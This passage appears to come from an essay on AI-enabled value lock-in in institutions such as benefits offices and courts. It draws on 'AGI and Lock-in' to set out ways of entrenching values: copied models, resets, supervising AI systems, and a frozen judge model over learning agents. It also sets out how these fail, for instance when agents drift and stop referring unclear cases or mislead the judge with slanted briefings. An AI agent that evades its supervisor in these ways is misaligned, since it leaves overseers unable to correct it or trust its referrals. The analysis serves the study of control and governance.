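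Training on people's ratings has a similar weakness. Qiu and colleagues argue in *ProgressGym* that a model trained this way takes on its raters' moral blind spots. Frequent retraining updates those blind spots but doesn't remove them. If an office trained its system on managers' approval, the system would follow the managers' views even if claimants and courts had long since rejected them.

People with equal access to the system can have unequal influence over it. In Thejaswi and colleagues' theory, people who ignore the model's style influence the shared norm most, because their writing still expresses their own preferences when it reaches the training data. If a fifth of users don't conform at all and the rest move 80% of the way towards the model, that fifth determines 56% of the norm. This could help a reform movement that sticks to its new words or, equally, an organised group that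 wants the old ones back.

Personalisation protects minorities better, at least in theory. In the simulations, variety after 200 steps was three times as high when each model learned only from its own user as when all models learned from everyone. But a public office can't personalise a legal standard. Two tenants are entitled to the same rule on notice, so somebody has to decide whose view of reasonable notice the system will learn.

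### Keeping values fixed on purpose

Besides locking in its values by accident, an institution could try to preserve them deliberately, using fixed and learning systems together. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that advanced AI would make this feasible for millions of years and perhaps trillions. The paper assumes artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. It doesn't estimate how likely anyone is to attempt this.

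1. The institution stores its values in a mind instead of a text. Nobody can ask the authors of the Bible about dilemmas that later technology created, because they wrote down too little of what they thought. An AI system could discuss thousands of borderline cases with the founders before the institution saved it.

2. It copies that mind exactly. If three copies of a piece of data each have a 1% chance of an independent error, a majority vote is wrong about 0.03% of the time, and with five copies about 0.001%. Copies in distant places protect against fires and earthquakes.

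3. It gives the work to AI systems that pursue its values and so have no reason to strike or refuse an order.

4. It prevents the working systems from drifting. It resets them often to a state it has tested, has other systems supervise them, and starts up a fresh copy of the stored mind for difficult decisions.

5. It keeps rivals too weak to overthrow it, which requires economic and military dominance and some surveillance.

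Such permanence has little historical precedent, but Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that the old causes of instability could disappear. Foreign armies ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years, and a world government would have no foreign enemies. Leaders die and their successors want different things, whereas software can run indefinitely. Ageing may matter less than this implies, though. The paper mentions an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggesting that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without it.

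The institution wouldn't need to be perfectly stable at first. A government that was secure for a few decades could use that time to make itself secure for centuries. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity" in *Bootstrapping to viatopia* (2025).

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are confident in the steps on storage and dominance. They are less sure that people can build AI that reliably pursues the intended values and keeps them, though they think it likely with enough time and money. They are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, partly because an institution could achieve that by stopping nearly all change.

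### What a frozen copy can't do

Exact copying will keep a stored AI system the same for a thousand years, but the system may not understand the questions people ask it by then. Learning about the changed world would also change the system. Error correction removes accidental changes to the data, but it won't detect changes caused by learning.

The frozen copy provides an unchanging standard, but the institution has to get almost everything else it needs from learning or new research. It must recognise new weapons, repair machines that didn't exist when it stored its values, and keep up with competitors. The Forethought paper acknowledges that constantly resetting every system would make competent action impossible.

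Formation Research, an organisation that studies how to prevent lock-in, agrees that digital systems could preserve values without error. But it proposes restarts as a way to break lock-in, because a restarted system would return to goals that no longer fit the world, and others could use the interruption to take control from it. Resetting one AI judge or clerk while the other systems keep working protects an institution's values, but the institution may lose control if the system that runs everything restarts.

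While Japan was largely isolated, it almost completely suppressed the use of guns, but this arrangement lasted only as long as nobody challenged it. The government began to rearm after an American fleet arrived in 1853. To avoid being forced to change in the same way, a dominant institution would have to stay at the forefront of AI technology or stop everyone else from getting ahead of it.

Competition puts more pressure on some institutions than others to replace fixed models. A shop whose pricing model never changes will lose customers to one whose model adapts. A benefits office has no competitors, so it can keep using a badly outdated model without losing claimants. Competition therefore limits lock-in least in courts and agencies, where people can't take their case elsewhere.

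### A frozen judge over learning agents

The most durable arrangement seems to combine a fixed model that acts as a judge with agents that keep learning. For example, a government might save a model in 2030 that reflects its view of what a household is. Learning agents handle the daily claims and adapt to new forms, jobs and living arrangements. When a case is unclear, an agent starts a fresh copy of the judge, describes the case and follows the ruling. The government then deletes that copy so that no judge accumulates experience that could change its rulings.

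This would solve part of the problem. Ten years of pressure from managers couldn't make the judge more lenient, because every copy starts from the same state. The agents could improve without deciding for themselves what the office is for. But the judge gets all its information about the world from others, which creates several difficulties.

A fixed model acting as a judge needs a briefing on what has changed since it was trained, and the briefing can mislead it. By 2060, for example, people may share homes in ways that the judge has never encountered, and a summary can make the same flat sound like a family home or a hostel. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest giving several copies of the model different summaries and comparing their answers. If each of five copies had an independent 20% chance of being misled, a majority would be misled only 6% of the time. But if learning agents wrote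 all five summaries and had drifted in the same direction, the copies would all be misled together, and the figure would stay at 20%.

As the judge takes in more information, it becomes better informed but less like the one the founders saved. A judge that reads thirty years of social history before ruling has done much of the learning that the reset was supposed to undo. The paper proposes comparing well-informed copies with less informed ones and treating strong disagreement as a warning, but the disagreement can't show which copy is right. A judge from 1950 that learned what later generations learned about marriage might have changed its view for good reasons, and its uninformed copy would have reported the change as drift.

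When the copies can't agree, an institution that fears drift could choose a safe but inferior option and avoid the question in future. At the extreme, it could stop philosophical and technological progress. It would then no longer need the learning agents, but it would survive only if nobody outside it was still making progress.

The agents also decide which cases are unclear. An agent that has come to treat all lodgers as family will consider their cases clear and refer none of them to the judge. Random checks would catch this, provided the judge could follow the agents' reasoning, which becomes harder as the agents improve. The paper suggests making new systems only slightly more capable than their supervisors and using many supervisors for each, but an institution with fast-moving rivals might not be able to move in such small steps.

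These objections make it doubtful that the arrangement would last for millions of years. They are much weaker against a lock-in of twenty or thirty years, because the world would still be similar enough for the judge to handle most cases. A mild version doesn't require advanced AI. An office that accepts a new model only if its decisions match the old one's on 95% of test claims is already using a frozen judge, even if it replaces its models every year and lets them learn between replacements.

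Whether such a judge locks an institution in depends on who may replace it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman note that an institution could resist every source of change except a few that it endorses, such as a democratic vote. A frozen judge that parliament could overrule or retire would protect the law from gradual drift in the agents and from managers who preferred a convenient reading. If the agency alone could retire the judge, claimants who wanted it replaced would have to persuade the officials who chose its standard.
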